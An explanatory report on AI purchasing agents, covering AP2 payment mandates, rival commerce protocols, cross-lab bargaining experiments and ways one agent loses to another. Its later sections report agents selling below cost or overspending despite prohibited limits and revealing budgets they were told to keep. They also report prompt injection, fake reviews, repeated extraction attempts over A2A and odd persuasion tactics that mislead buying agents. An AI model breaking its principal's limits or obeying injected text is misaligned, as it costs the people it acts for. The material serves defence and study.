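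That night the agents agree on 85. The wholesaler signs a checkout, a document listing the goods, price and other terms of the order. The shop's agent signs a closed Payment Mandate for 85 and sends it with the open Payment Mandate to the owner's wallet. The wallet checks that 85 is within the cap and that the wholesaler is on the list, then returns a payment token for this order. The shop's agent sends the wholesaler the token and both Checkout Mandates.

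The wholesaler now makes three checks:

- **Signatures.** Someone it trusts must have signed the open mandate, and the agent whose key appears there must have signed the closed one.
- **The order.** The closed mandate contains a hash, a short fingerprint of the checkout. It must match the checkout that the wholesaler itself signed, so nobody can reuse the mandate for a different order.
- **The limits.** The seller and goods must be among those the owner allowed. If the wholesaler's software doesn't recognise a limit, it must treat that limit as failed. It can then ask for the owner to come back and approve the order in person.

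The wholesaler's payment processor separately checks that the token covers this order. The wholesaler and the processor each return a signed receipt.

This partly fills a gap in A2A, which has no standard offer or acceptance. The signed checkout serves as a definite offer, and the closed mandate comes close to an acceptance. But everything the agents wrote before the checkout is still ordinary text.

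AP2 is weaker against an agent that uses the same permission twice. The owner wanted one case, but her agent could sign orders with two sellers at once and spend up to 200. The specification forbids an agent to present a second order until the first has been refused. That rule depends on the agent's own software, which the designers treat as a potential attacker. The shop's developers can reduce the risk by keeping the signing key in ordinary code that the model can't control. Wallets and card networks may also reject overlapping mandates, but AP2 doesn't require them to.

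### Does a cap of 100 reveal the buyer's reservation price?

AP2 doesn't normally show the cap to the wholesaler. The cap is in the Payment Mandate, and the wholesaler gets the Checkout Mandate. Version 0.2 defines limits only on sellers and goods for the Checkout Mandate. The wholesaler also signs its price before it sees any mandate, so it can't use a mandate to bargain. The agent must also hide the parts of a mandate that a checker doesn't need. For example, the wholesaler can confirm that it's on the owner's list without seeing which two competitors are on it.

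But whoever checks that 85 is below the cap has to see the cap. AP2 lets one company play several roles, so a large wholesaler might process its own payments. It could then receive the open Payment Mandate with the payment token and learn that the shop would have paid 100. A dishonest wholesaler could reject the payment and issue a new checkout at 99. Even an honest one would know the limit when the shop placed its next order. A cryptographic range proof can show that a number is below a limit without revealing the limit, but AP2's standard list of constraints doesn't include it.

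The owner's cap need not equal her reservation price. Suppose she would pay up to 100. A cap of 90 hides that limit from anyone who sees the mandate, but her agent has to ask her before agreeing to any price between 90 and 100. A cap of 120 also hides her limit, but a manipulated agent could then spend 120. Whatever cap she sets, her agent could still reveal her real limit in a message.

### Competing commerce protocols

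Merchants face several other schemes, which differ in who vouches for the agent. Google's Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) covers the wider purchase, including checkout. It can carry AP2 mandates only if both the merchant and the shopping platform support the AP2 extension. Otherwise, the merchant has to rely more on the platform.

OpenAI and Stripe announced their Agentic Commerce Protocol 13 days after AP2. It connects a chat assistant directly to a merchant's checkout and pays with a Stripe token, according to *Protocol Deep Dive*, a guide to AP2. The merchant therefore trusts the platform and the payment company more than any document from the buyer. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, from October 2025, checks that an agent is authentic by having it sign its web requests, according to the same guide. Mastercard's Verifiable Intent, which Google helped develop, is closer to AP2. Kaushik,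 the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, presents the two as a common foundation for payments by agents.

It's much less clear who pays when something goes wrong. With an ordinary online card payment, the merchant usually bears the cost of fraud, unless the bank has verified the buyer through a system such as 3-D Secure. An agent can also make a payment that is properly authorised but mistaken. In either case, AP2's mandates and receipts provide evidence, but the payment networks decide who is liable.

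That evidence would probably help the wholesaler more than the shop. If the shop's owner denied ordering any paper, the wholesaler could produce her signed limits and an order that met them. If someone had tricked her agent into paying 99, the same documents would show that she had authorised the payment. A signature under Visa's scheme would help the wholesaler less, since it could show which agent placed the order but not what the owner had asked for. Disputes under OpenAI and Stripe's protocol presumably follow the rules of the underlying payment method.

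The bank handling the dispute may not have the mandate. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reported in October that merchants, card issuers and networks don't routinely share information about what a consumer authorised. EMVCo, the technical body for card specifications, has published a draft framework for sharing this information and asked for comments.

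PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) advises merchants not to wait for a single winning protocol, because there probably won't be one. Ant International, Visa and Mastercard are working to make their protocols interoperable (McConvey, *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable*, 2026). Until they succeed, a wholesaler that wants orders from every kind of agent may have to trust a different company for each kind.

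### A key is not a model

Even if every check succeeds, the wholesaler knows only that the holder of a certain key signed the order and that someone it trusts vouched for the permission. AP2's mandates have a field for the agent's public key but none for its model, so every signature would still be valid if the agent switched to another lab's model. (Proving which model is running requires evidence from the machine itself.)

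AP2 is meant to limit what agents can do without anyone having to trust them. This makes sense for payments, because a cap of 100 limits the loss on an order whichever model is running. But no mandate stops the shop's agent from later inventing a complaint, or the wholesaler from sending a cheaper grade of paper than it signed for.

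## How well do agents on different labs' models bargain with each other?

A mandate can stop the print shop's agent from paying more than 100 for the paper, but whether the shop pays 65 or 99 depends on how the two agents bargain. In experiments with models from 2025 and earlier, agents on rival labs' models usually reached a deal when one was possible. How they divided the surplus varied greatly with the models on each side, and the same model could bargain well as a buyer and badly as a seller.

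### What a single price scores

Researchers measure bargaining in several ways, and the measures can rank the same agents differently. Suppose the wholesaler's list price is 110. With limits of 60 and 100, five possible outcomes would score as follows:

| Outcome | Deal? | Surplus realised | Seller's share | Buyer's share | Discount from list price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price of 65 | Yes | 40 of 40 | 12.5% | 87.5% | 41% |
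| Price of 85 | Yes | 40 of 40 | 62.5% | 37.5% | 23% |
| Price of 99 | Yes | 40 of 40 | 97.5% | 2.5% | 10% |
| Price of 105 | Yes | 40 of 40 | 112.5% | −12.5% | 5% |
| No deal | No | 0 of 40 | None | None | None |

The deal rate, the fraction of negotiations that end in agreement, is the same at all four prices. So is efficiency, the fraction of the available surplus that the two sides realise between them, because a higher price only moves money from buyer to seller. You need each side's share of the surplus to see that the buyer did well at 65 and terribly at 99. The discount can even make a bad deal look good, since at 105 the shop saves 5% on the list price but pays more than its own limit.

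A high deal rate or a high average price doesn't guarantee a high profit. If an item costs the seller 60, closing ten sales out of ten at 65 earns 50 in total, closing six at 90 earns 180, and closing one at 99 earns 39. Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, rank models by average share multiplied by deal rate, which avoids judging them by deal rate or price alone.

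### Which experiments crossed labs?

Many published figures come from self-play, in which copies of one model take both sides. If a model's buyers get 90% of the surplus in self-play, the reason could be that the model buys well or that it sells badly, and the result alone can't show which.

Five studies provide most of the evidence. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had agents haggle over 50 real products, including electronics, vehicles and houses. Both agents knew the retail price, only the seller knew the wholesale cost, and the buyer had one of five budgets. Bergemann and colleagues used 600 listings of consumer goods with hidden reservation prices, and in 200 of them no price suited both sides. In *The Illusion of Rationality*, Ríos, Manrique and colleagues (2025) ran a simpler sale in which the seller's minimum was 40 and the buyer's maximum was 60.

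In the other two studies, the agents negotiated more than price. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) used a car sale with ten terms, such as price, colour and warranty. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026), a supplier and a retailer negotiated a quantity and a total payment.

In this table, a pairing fixes which model buys and which one sells:

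| Study | Labs | Negotiations | Between labs | Two models from one lab | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu, Sun and colleagues | OpenAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba | About 20,000 | 48 pairings | 24 pairings | 9 pairings |
| Ríos and colleagues | Google, OpenAI, Anthropic | 720 in the sale | 22 pairings | 8 pairings | 6 pairings |
| Bergemann and colleagues | OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek | 15,000 | 16 pairings | 4 pairings | 5 pairings |
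| Cosentino and colleagues | Alibaba, then DeepSeek | 100 per condition | None | None | All |
| Liang and Xu | OpenAI, Google, Alibaba | 9,840 | 1,440 negotiations | 480 negotiations | Nearly all the rest |

### Most pairs reach a deal

In Liang and Xu's experiment, the seller makes each unit for 30 and the buyer resells it for 60. Only the buyer knows whether demand will average 80 units or 40. Ordering too few units loses sales and ordering too many leaves some unsold, so two agents can reach a deal and still miss some of the available profit. For example, if they agreed on 60 units when demand averaged 80, they would lose about 17% of that profit, however they split the rest.

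All 1,440 of the negotiations between labs ended in agreement, and the pairs realised between 95.1% and 98.7% of the surplus. (The study's headline figures of 98.9% agreement and 95.4% efficiency come from self-play and include older, weaker models.)

Liang and Xu also compare the agents with a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which each side makes the best offers it can given its beliefs about the other and updates those beliefs as offers arrive. Bargainers who followed it would settle in 1.25 rounds on average, but the models took 2.98 in self-play. The prompts penalize delay by multiplying each side's gain by a factor, from 0.4 to 0.9, for every extra round. If both sides of the paper sale had a factor of 0.9, a deal in the third round would be worth 32.4 instead of 40.

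Counted this way, the models realised only 66% of the surplus, against 96% for ideal bargainers. The gap is less alarming than it sounds, because agents exchange offers in seconds and few buyers of paper lose a tenth of their gain in that time. Liang and Xu say the figure is best read as a stress test.

When a deal was possible in Bergemann and colleagues' tournament, the share of negotiations that reached one ranged from 86% with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the buyer to 98% with OpenAI's o3 as the buyer. These averages include negotiations between two copies of the same model.

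A high deal rate is weak evidence that an agent bargains well. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) had 18 models run a simulated business and bargain with simulated suppliers. Of 12,060 completed negotiations with honest suppliers, only 73 ended without a deal. Yet the models' average price scores ranged from 0.60 to 0.81, on a scale where accepting the first quote earned 0.50.

Closing a lot of deals can be a sign of bad bargaining. In the consumer-market study, one of the five budgets was below the seller's cost, so any deal at that budget broke either the buyer's limit or the seller's. GPT-3.5 and Qwen2.5-7B closed more deals than average at every budget, but they also broke limits most often. GPT-4o-mini had the highest profit rate per sale but made few sales. GPT-4.1 balanced profit rate with number of sales and made 13 times GPT-3.5's total profit.

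Bergemann and colleagues found the same trade-off when they trained Qwen3-14B, one of Alibaba's open models, on transcripts of another model's negotiations. As a seller facing GPT-4.1, the trained model took more than half of the surplus in the deals it closed, up from 39%. But its deal rate fell from 97% to 49%, so it did worse than before when failed negotiations are included.

### Who gets the surplus?

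The strongest bargainer in that tournament, o3, averaged 47% of the surplus as a buyer and 77% as a seller. Both extremes came from pairings between labs. o3 took 61.8% when it bought from DeepSeek-V3, while Gemini 2.5 Flash kept only 11.6% when it bought from o3. With the same splits in the paper sale, the shop would pay about 75 in the first case and 95 in the second. (Stronger models also got better prices in Anthropic's Project Deal, where employees' agents traded real belongings, but all of those agents ran on Claude.)

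Liang and Xu's three flagship models give a clearer view of what happens when the other side's model changes. This table shows the buyer's share of the surplus for each pairing:

| | GPT-5.2 buys | Gemini 3 Pro buys | Qwen3-Max buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.2 sells** | 38% (self-play) | 54% | 59% |
| **Gemini 3 Pro sells** | 43% | 54% (self-play) | 61% |
| **Qwen3-Max sells** | 66% | 79% | 91% (self-play) |

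Qwen3-Max is a good buyer, but self-play overstates its strength. It captured 91% of the surplus as a buyer in self-play in large part because it is a weak seller. It also gave up 79% of the surplus when selling to Gemini and 66% when selling to GPT.

Liang and Xu describe Gemini as the strongest of the three when models from different labs bargain, which is fair overall because it came out ahead of both rivals once each pair had swapped roles. But its 67% average as a buyer makes it look better at buying than it was. Gemini bought from Qwen, the softest seller, while Qwen's 60% average comes from buying only from the two tougher sellers. Against any one seller in the table, Qwen got a better deal than Gemini did.

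Liang and Xu conclude that the lab behind a model predicts who gets the surplus better than the model's capability does. The cross-lab tests can't establish this because they used only one model from each lab, so the differences could come from the individual models rather than the labs. In self-play, the buyer's share was between 38% and 42% for all three OpenAI models, which gives the claim some support, but it ranged from 53% to 91% for the three Qwen models.

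No lab wins consistently in other experiments either. o3 finished ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro in Bergemann and colleagues' tournament. In the sale run by Ríos and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only model that tended to beat its opponents as both buyer and seller, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet sold well but bought poorly. GPT-5 was the clear leader at haggling over a single price in *PieArena*, a 13-model contest by Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026).

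A company would therefore do better to follow Liang and Xu's recommendation and test the particular pair of models instead of relying on the labs' names. This advice is hard for rivals to follow because they often can't find out which model the other side is using.

### Does the buyer's model or the seller's matter more?

Zhu, Sun and colleagues found that the seller's model affected the average discount much more than the buyer's model did. Changing the buyer's model moved the discount by at most 2.6 percentage points when GPT-3.5 was selling, while changing the seller's model moved it by up to 14.9 points when GPT-3.5 was buying.

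Later results also suggest that the choice of seller matters more than the choice of buyer, but by a much smaller margin. In Bergemann and colleagues' tournament, the gap between the best and worst model was 27 points of surplus among sellers and 23 among buyers. Averaging the rows and columns of Liang and Xu's results gives a gap of 28 points among sellers and 21 among buyers, but this pattern depends on including Qwen3-Max. Between GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro alone, the choice of buyer matters more. The large difference in the 2025 study may be partly due to its set-up, in which only the seller knew the wholesale cost and some budgets left the buyer little or no room to bargain.

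The same study probably understates what a weak seller loses. It compared pairs of DeepSeek-R1 agents with pairs in which an older or smaller model from another lab took one side, using 39 cases where every pair reached a deal. Weak buyers paid 1% to 2% more, and weak sellers earned 7% to 14% less. But the sellers' figure measures the fall in price, and their profit would fall by more. If the price of the wholesaler's paper dropped by 14%, from 85 to 73, the wholesaler's profit would fall from 25 to 13.

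Neither buyers nor sellers had a consistent advantage across the studies. Sellers took most of the surplus in nearly all of Bergemann and colleagues' pairings, where the seller always named the first price. Buyers averaged about 60% of the surplus in Liang and Xu's negotiations between labs. In self-play, Ríos and colleagues found that sellers did better when the surplus was small and buyers did better when it was large, with the advantage switching at a surplus of about 50 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 65 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. This would make sense if a seller's asking price doesn't rise much with the amount the buyer would pay, because the buyer then keeps most of any extra surplus.

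### Opening offers

As a seller, o3 opened at about three times its reservation price, while the other four models in the tournament opened at about twice theirs. For the wholesaler, whose limit is 60, that would mean asking for about 180 instead of about 120. o3 then lowered its price faster than any other seller, and it ended up with the largest share of the surplus and the highest deal rate.

Ríos and colleagues looked for anchoring, in which the first number in a negotiation pulls later ones towards it. They rescaled the opening and final prices so that the seller's limit was 0 and the buyer's was 1. When each model bargained with a copy of itself, the rank correlation between the two prices was 0.78 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 0.91 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A correlation of 1 would mean that a higher opening price always went with a higher final price.

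The rescaling alone could produce much of this correlation. Suppose every seller opened at 50 and every game ended at 45. The opening price would not predict the final price, but the rescaled prices would still move together as the limits changed from game to game. In the actual games, sellers opened at 50 very often, whatever their costs.

Cosentino and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing actual prices. In 123 sedan sales, the first price in the conversation predicted the final price well, but the importance of price to either side predicted it poorly. But none of these researchers assigned opening prices at random, so it's hard to say how much a given agent would gain by asking for more.

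### Knowing what the other side wants

A good bargainer also uses what it learns about its counterparty. If the wholesaler's agent finds out that the shop cares mainly about getting the paper by Thursday, it can promise delivery by then and ask for a higher price in return.

Cosentino and colleagues tested this skill with copies of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B on both sides of the car sale. In some runs they gave one or both agents a ranked list of the other's priorities. The informed agents understood the list, and by the middle of a negotiation, roughly 70% of what they had written in their reasoning about the other side's main priorities was correct.

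But telling the seller what the buyer wanted helped the buyer. On a scale where 0 is no better than walking away and 1 is ideal, the buyer's average score rose from 0.65 to 0.72 and the seller's fell from 0.45 to 0.40. The fraction of negotiations that failed rose from 13% to 22%. Sellers tended to give buyers what they wanted without asking for anything in return. For example, the final price was almost the same whether the seller or the buyer had given way on the model of car or its interior.

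The researchers then made each agent name something to give and something to ask for before every offer. Among informed agents, the seller's average rose slightly, from 0.44 to 0.46, but that average leaves out failed negotiations, which rose from 13% to 20%. If each failure counts as 0, the seller's average falls from 0.38 to 0.37. Either way the change is tiny, so the instruction didn't fix the problem.

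Cosentino and colleagues repeated their experiments with DeepSeek-R1, but they never paired models from different labs in a negotiation. Another lab's model might use the same information better, especially against a seller this accommodating.

### Budget breaches and overpayment

Some agents agreed to prices that their instructions prohibited. In the consumer-market study, Qwen2.5-7B went over budget in 11.8% of cases as a buyer and sold below cost in 7.9% as a seller. GPT-3.5 did so in 6.3% and 5.8% of cases, respectively. Most of the newer models broke their limits less than 3% of the time.

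Liang and Xu found a similar divide. In self-play, 36% of GPT-4o-mini's negotiations ended in a contract that lost money for one side, but none of the flagship models' negotiations did. When models from different labs negotiated, three of the 1,440 contracts lost money, all with Qwen3-Max as the seller.

A forceful counterparty can make these mistakes more common. In the listings where no price suited both sides, GPT-4.1 sold below its limit in 11.5% of negotiations with o3, a model from its own lab, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, from a rival lab, did so in 9.5%. Ordinary code can prevent such sales by checking the price against the limit before the agent commits, as AP2's mandates do for the buyer's payment.

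A buyer agent can overpay without exceeding its budget. When Zhu, Sun and colleagues gave buyers a budget 20% above the retail price, some paid more than retail. This often happened after the seller asked for the budget and the buyer revealed it, despite being told not to unless necessary. The DeepSeek models, GPT-4.1, o4-mini and o3 avoided this mistake.

Buyers also got smaller discounts when they had larger budgets, with a gap of nearly 9 percentage points between the highest and lowest average discounts. Part of this is because a buyer who can't afford the retail price must either get a discount or leave without a deal. But the researchers also saw well-funded buyers accept the first price that fell within their budget. Setting a cap of 120 to hide a real limit of 100 therefore has a drawback, because the shop's agent may not bargain very hard if it treats the cap as its budget.

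### Prompts and the software around the model

Bergemann and colleagues advised every agent in its prompt to open aggressively and pace its concessions. The tournament therefore partly measures how well each model follows expert advice, and the ranking might change if the prompts omitted it.

Liang and Xu tested the effect of prompts directly. In negotiations between different labs' models, buyers took 81% of the surplus when the prompt made delay much costlier for the seller, but only 46% when it made delay much costlier for the buyer. That gap is about twice the largest change from swapping two labs' models between roles.

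They also report that four factors together explained only 15% of the variation in how self-play pairs split the surplus. Patience, meaning how little a side loses by waiting, accounted for 90% of that explained variation. The lab was not one of the four factors.

Removing the agents' written messages, so that they exchanged only numbers, raised the buyer's share from 42% to 51% when GPT-5-mini bargained with itself, but made no detectable difference when GPT-5.2 did.

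The software that a builder runs a model in can also change its ranking. Zhu, Cui and colleagues adapted cases from business-school negotiation courses and had each of their 13 models play every other model six times in each role, so only some pairings crossed labs. They ran the models both on their own and inside software that tracked the negotiation and planned each round. With the software, ERNIE-4.5, from the Chinese company Baidu, rose from 12th place to 7th in cases with several terms. When two Claude Opus 4.5 agents negotiated a job offer with each other, the software raised their joint surplus from 80% of the maximum to 90%. Pairs of trained business students averaged 87%.

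This makes it hard to compare scores from different experiments. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026), which tests rule-checked bargaining over A2A, gives the same warning about differences in models and software settings.

### How current are the results?

The newest models in these cross-lab tests, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, date from late 2025. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no published cross-lab bargaining test of models from late 2026. The breach rates for GPT-3.5 and Qwen2.5-7B are probably a poor guide to the agents that companies would use now. The uneven division of surplus seems more likely to persist, because the gaps were large even among flagship models that made almost no outright mistakes.

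Some benchmarks test models from 2026 but don't have them bargain with each other. *TERMS Bench* (2026) scores 13 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on the same 1,800 negotiations. Claude Opus 4.7 had the best price score in *E-Commerce Bench*, where it bargained with simulated suppliers. A model that does well there could still do badly against a strong agent from another lab.

*Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (De Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues, November 2026) is the most recent experiment, though it uses older models. It placed nine language models in a simulated freight market with conventional bargaining programs. In 36 comparisons with the two strongest programs, the language models did significantly worse in 32 and significantly better in none.

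The models had between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters and ran on a single workstation with a limit of 90 seconds per response. A 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 ended up with a trading partner only 2.5% of the time because its responses hit that limit. It may bargain well on faster hardware.

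## How does one side's agent lose out to the other's?

Suppose the print shop's agent buys the case of paper for 99, just under its limit of 100. The shop's owner can see that she got a poor deal, but she can't tell why from the price alone. Her agent may have bargained less well than the wholesaler's. The wholesaler may have manipulated her agent, for example by planting instructions on a product page. Or the town's print shop agents may have coordinated badly, perhaps by all going to the same wholesaler that morning while another had paper to spare.

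It helps to reserve "exploitation" for cases where the counterparty profits from a weakness that the principal would fix if she knew about it. Outmatched and manipulated agents can both be exploited in this sense. Coordination failures usually don't count, because often nobody profits from them.

### A stronger model against a weaker one

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) measured what a weaker agent costs its principal in real trades. In December 2025, 69 employees at Anthropic's San Francisco office let Claude agents buy and sell their belongings. Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell, what they might buy and how their agent should negotiate. Each agent had $100 to spend. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals on the company's Slack without checking back with anyone.

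Anthropic ran four copies of this market in parallel with the same employees. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's frontier model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. Only one of the four markets, an all-Opus one, was real. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then met and exchanged the goods. Participants didn't know which market was real until they had filled in a survey.

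The stronger model got better prices on both sides. For the same item, Opus sellers earned $2.68 more than Haiku sellers, and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less than Haiku buyers. The average price was about $20, so having the weaker agent cost roughly an eighth of the price. Single items could move much further. One broken folding bike went from the same seller to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. Opus users also completed about two more deals each. (Anthropic notes that the price effects could be overestimates if Opus agents were better at finding good opportunities in the first place.)

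The participants hardly noticed the difference between the two models' deals. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, Opus's deals averaged 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's, a split that could easily be chance.

They had seen the results of all four markets before they answered, but a gap of two or three dollars is probably hard to spot in a handful of deals for different objects. Anthropic needed 782 deals to measure it, and a print shop that buys paper once a week would take 15 years to make that many.

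Telling an agent to bargain hard made no significant difference. Sellers who asked for aggressive tactics got about $6 more per item, but they had set asking prices about $26 higher, which explained nearly all of the gap. Their items were no more likely to sell, and buyers who asked for aggressive tactics didn't pay less. Prompts had a much larger effect in Liang and Xu's experiments, but those prompts changed how much each side lost by waiting as well as the agent's manner.

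Project Deal used two models from the same lab, so it offers limited evidence about trade between rivals. The large Claude model beat the small one, but this doesn't show how either would do against GPT or Gemini, whose training may have given them different habits, such as how readily they split the difference. The participants were also coworkers, and for that reason one told Claude that it was important "to be thought of as nice and not a haggler", an instruction that a wholesaler is unlikely to give its agent.

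### Strong models can lose badly too

An agent can end up with a lopsided price even when its model is no weaker than the other side's. Microsoft Research's *SocialReasoning-Bench* tested GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash as buyers against a seller that always ran on Gemini 3 Flash. The buyers, including the one running the same model as the seller, closed nearly every deal but gave away almost all of the surplus.

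Gemini 3 Flash did no better as a buyer, even with a higher reasoning setting than the copy selling to it, so the seller can't have won by running on a better model. The set-up may have favoured the seller, which always spoke first and opened above the buyer's limit. Buyers did far better in Liang and Xu's negotiations.

The benchmark also scores how carefully an agent works by comparing each of its steps with what a simple rule-following negotiator would have done. GPT-4.1 bargained carelessly and got a poor price in 95% of its purchases, while the other three models bargained diligently and still got a poor price in roughly 90% of theirs. Adding instructions to advocate for the user raised GPT-5.4's share of the surplus by 12 percentage points but barely helped GPT-4.1.

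### Manipulation in Magentic Marketplace

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when businesses cheat, using a market simulated at Microsoft with 100 customer agents and 300 business agents. The businesses were fictional restaurants and building contractors. A customer might want a particular dish and outdoor seating, and a purchase succeeded only if it included everything the customer wanted. The customer's agent had to search for businesses, question their agents, collect proposals and pay.

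Some of the businesses put false material in their descriptions. They claimed awards they hadn't won, made up reviews, spread scare stories about competitors or used prompt injection. The effect depended heavily on the model that was buying:

| Customer agent's model | False awards, reviews and warnings | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | No effect | No effect |
| GPT-4.1 | Little effect | Little effect |
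| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Little effect | The strongest version shifted some payments |
| GPT-4o | Some effect | All payments went to the manipulator |
| GPT-OSS-20b | False awards and reviews won payments | All payments went to the manipulator |
| Qwen3-4B | False awards and reviews won payments | All payments went to the manipulator |
| Qwen3-14B | Too few payments to tell | Too few payments to tell |

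(A blog post on the same experiments, Microsoft Research's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), credits the perfect score to Sonnet 4 in its text, but its chart and the paper both name Sonnet 4.5.)

A business could also win by answering first, without lying. GPT-4o always took the first proposal it received, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 93% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 87%. Third proposals almost never won. Bansal and colleagues conclude that a quick reply gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage, larger than any other competitive factor they measured.

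The exact size of the advantage is somewhat uncertain, because the published rates are all multiples of one fifteenth and so each seems to rest on about 15 choices. For GPT-4.1 hiring contractors, the advantage was only 4.5-fold. The customers also lost nothing by taking the first proposal if the proposals were as alike as the businesses in the paper's companion test of search order.

An agent that accepts the first offer it receives would lose in a market where offers differ. If one wholesaler quotes 95 within a second and another quotes 70 a minute later, the agent overpays by 25. A wholesaler that knew about this habit could profit by investing in faster replies instead of lower prices. The problem is easy to fix. Smith's Contract Net (1980) set a closing time for bids, and a buyer's software can do the same by holding every offer until the deadline and then comparing them.

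### Do newer models resist prompt injection better?

They do on the standard tests. In *On Task, Off Track* (2026), which tried recent models on a widely used set of tasks called *AgentDojo*, attacks with a fixed goal succeeded at most 2.2% of the time on a single attempt. The rates rose when the attacker aimed for a wrong result that lay close to the agent's real task:

| Model | Fixed goal, one attempt | Nearby wrong result, one attempt | Nearby wrong result, three attempts |
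|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.7% | 3.4% | 7.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.0% | 5.4% | 10.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 1.5% | 6.2% | 16.4% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.7% | 13.1% | 27.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8% | 13.7% | 32.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 2.2% | 16.4% | 32.2% |

This is bad for trade, because a dishonest counterparty usually wants something close to the agent's task. The wholesaler wants a shop's agent to buy more paper or pay a higher price for it, not to delete files.

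Messages between agents seem especially vulnerable to injection. In *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026), injections passed between agents succeeded 31% of the time in a six-agent test system. *LivePI* (May 2026) found that injections in a group chat worked on every model it tested, while those in email worked between 2% and 20% of the time. The difference is probably due partly to how the surrounding software presents chat messages to the model. However, the agents in these systems mostly worked for one user, and a company can tell its agent to be warier of a stranger's agent than of a colleague's.

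*An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems* (2026) reports a small experiment that used A2A itself. Ten single attempts to extract sensitive information from linked agents all failed. When the attacker could keep trying, up to 15 times, three of five runs succeeded. Five runs is very few, but the result is worrying because a negotiation gives the other side many turns.

Some manipulation uses only bad arguments, with no hidden instructions. In *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents*, Huang, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave buyers about 30,000 strange persuasive tactics that a model had generated from Wikipedia articles. The sellers valued each coffee bean at $4, so they should never have accepted less. With the tactics in use, GPT-5.1 sold for less than $4 in 0.5% of negotiations, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 0.2% and the much smaller Qwen3-4B in 17.1%. GPT-5.1 never did so in 1,000 negotiations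 without the tactics. These rates probably understate the damage, because they leave out losses that keep the price above $4, as when a buyer talks a seller down from $6 to $4.10.

Newer models are also better at noticing lies. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test in which an agent had to choose routes using reports from four scouts, without any warning that a scout might be unreliable. One scout lied at a fixed rate. As the lies became more frequent, Claude Mythos 5 kept choosing correctly about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%. The agent could detect the lies because the scouts' reports overlapped. But a shop's agent that asks only the wholesaler whether paper is scarce this month has no other report to check the answer against.

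### Defences that don't depend on the model

*LivePI* concludes that stronger models alone may not solve the problem. Written warnings don't solve it either. Huang and colleagues point out that a rule in an agent's prompt protects against tricks its writer could imagine. The tactics that worked best in their tests were ones a human would have easily dismissed. They recommend generating many strange tactics and testing them on an agent before someone else tries them.

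The more dependable defences are in ordinary code. AP2's spending cap is one, although it can't prevent a bad price below the cap.

A builder can separate the part of the agent that reads sellers' messages from the part that chooses an offer. If the second part receives only each offer's price, quantity and delivery date, a false award can't sway it. But it also doesn't receive useful remarks that fall outside those fields, such as a warning that the paper jams in older printers. The builder can also limit how many messages a counterparty may send, and keep secrets the agent doesn't need, such as what other suppliers charge, out of its instructions.

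### When agents get in each other's way

Agents can do badly for their principals even when nobody is trying to take advantage of them. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied users who had to share something scarce. They compared giving each user a separate agent with having a single agent serve everyone. These are the results for Claude Opus 5, with separate agents that could message each other:

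| What the users shared | Measure of success | Separate agents | One shared agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| An overnight budget for AI computing | Value of the research jobs finished, out of the maximum | 30% | 64% |
| Testing time before a software release | Value of the code changes completed, out of the maximum | 81% | 92% |
| A fully booked clinic calendar | Urgent patients booked in time, with the displaced patient rebooked | 71% | 84% |
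| A group meal or trip | Bookings that honoured one user's special request | About half the shared agent's rate | |

When the groups sharing a computing budget grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 82% to 25% with GPT-5.6 Sol and from 66% to 10% with Claude Sonnet 5. Each team ran on a single model, so differences between labs can't explain why agents failed to act.

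In the group bookings, the agents acted too soon. The special request nearly always went to the agent that placed the order, but in a third to a half of cases the message hadn't entered that agent's context when it ordered. With a check that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages, 73% of Opus 5's failed bookings succeeded, compared with 46% when they were simply run again. In the clinic, clearer instructions about booking patients the same day raised the separate agents' success rate to 95%, above that of the shared agent.

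Rival developers can't copy the shared agent, because it would need access to both sides' limits. But they could require agents to read their messages before committing.

An unread message is enough to explain why the user's request disappeared, without anyone having gained, though the user might suspect foul play by another diner's agent. A bad sale transfers value from one side to the other, but when agents leave a computing budget unused, neither side gets the value.

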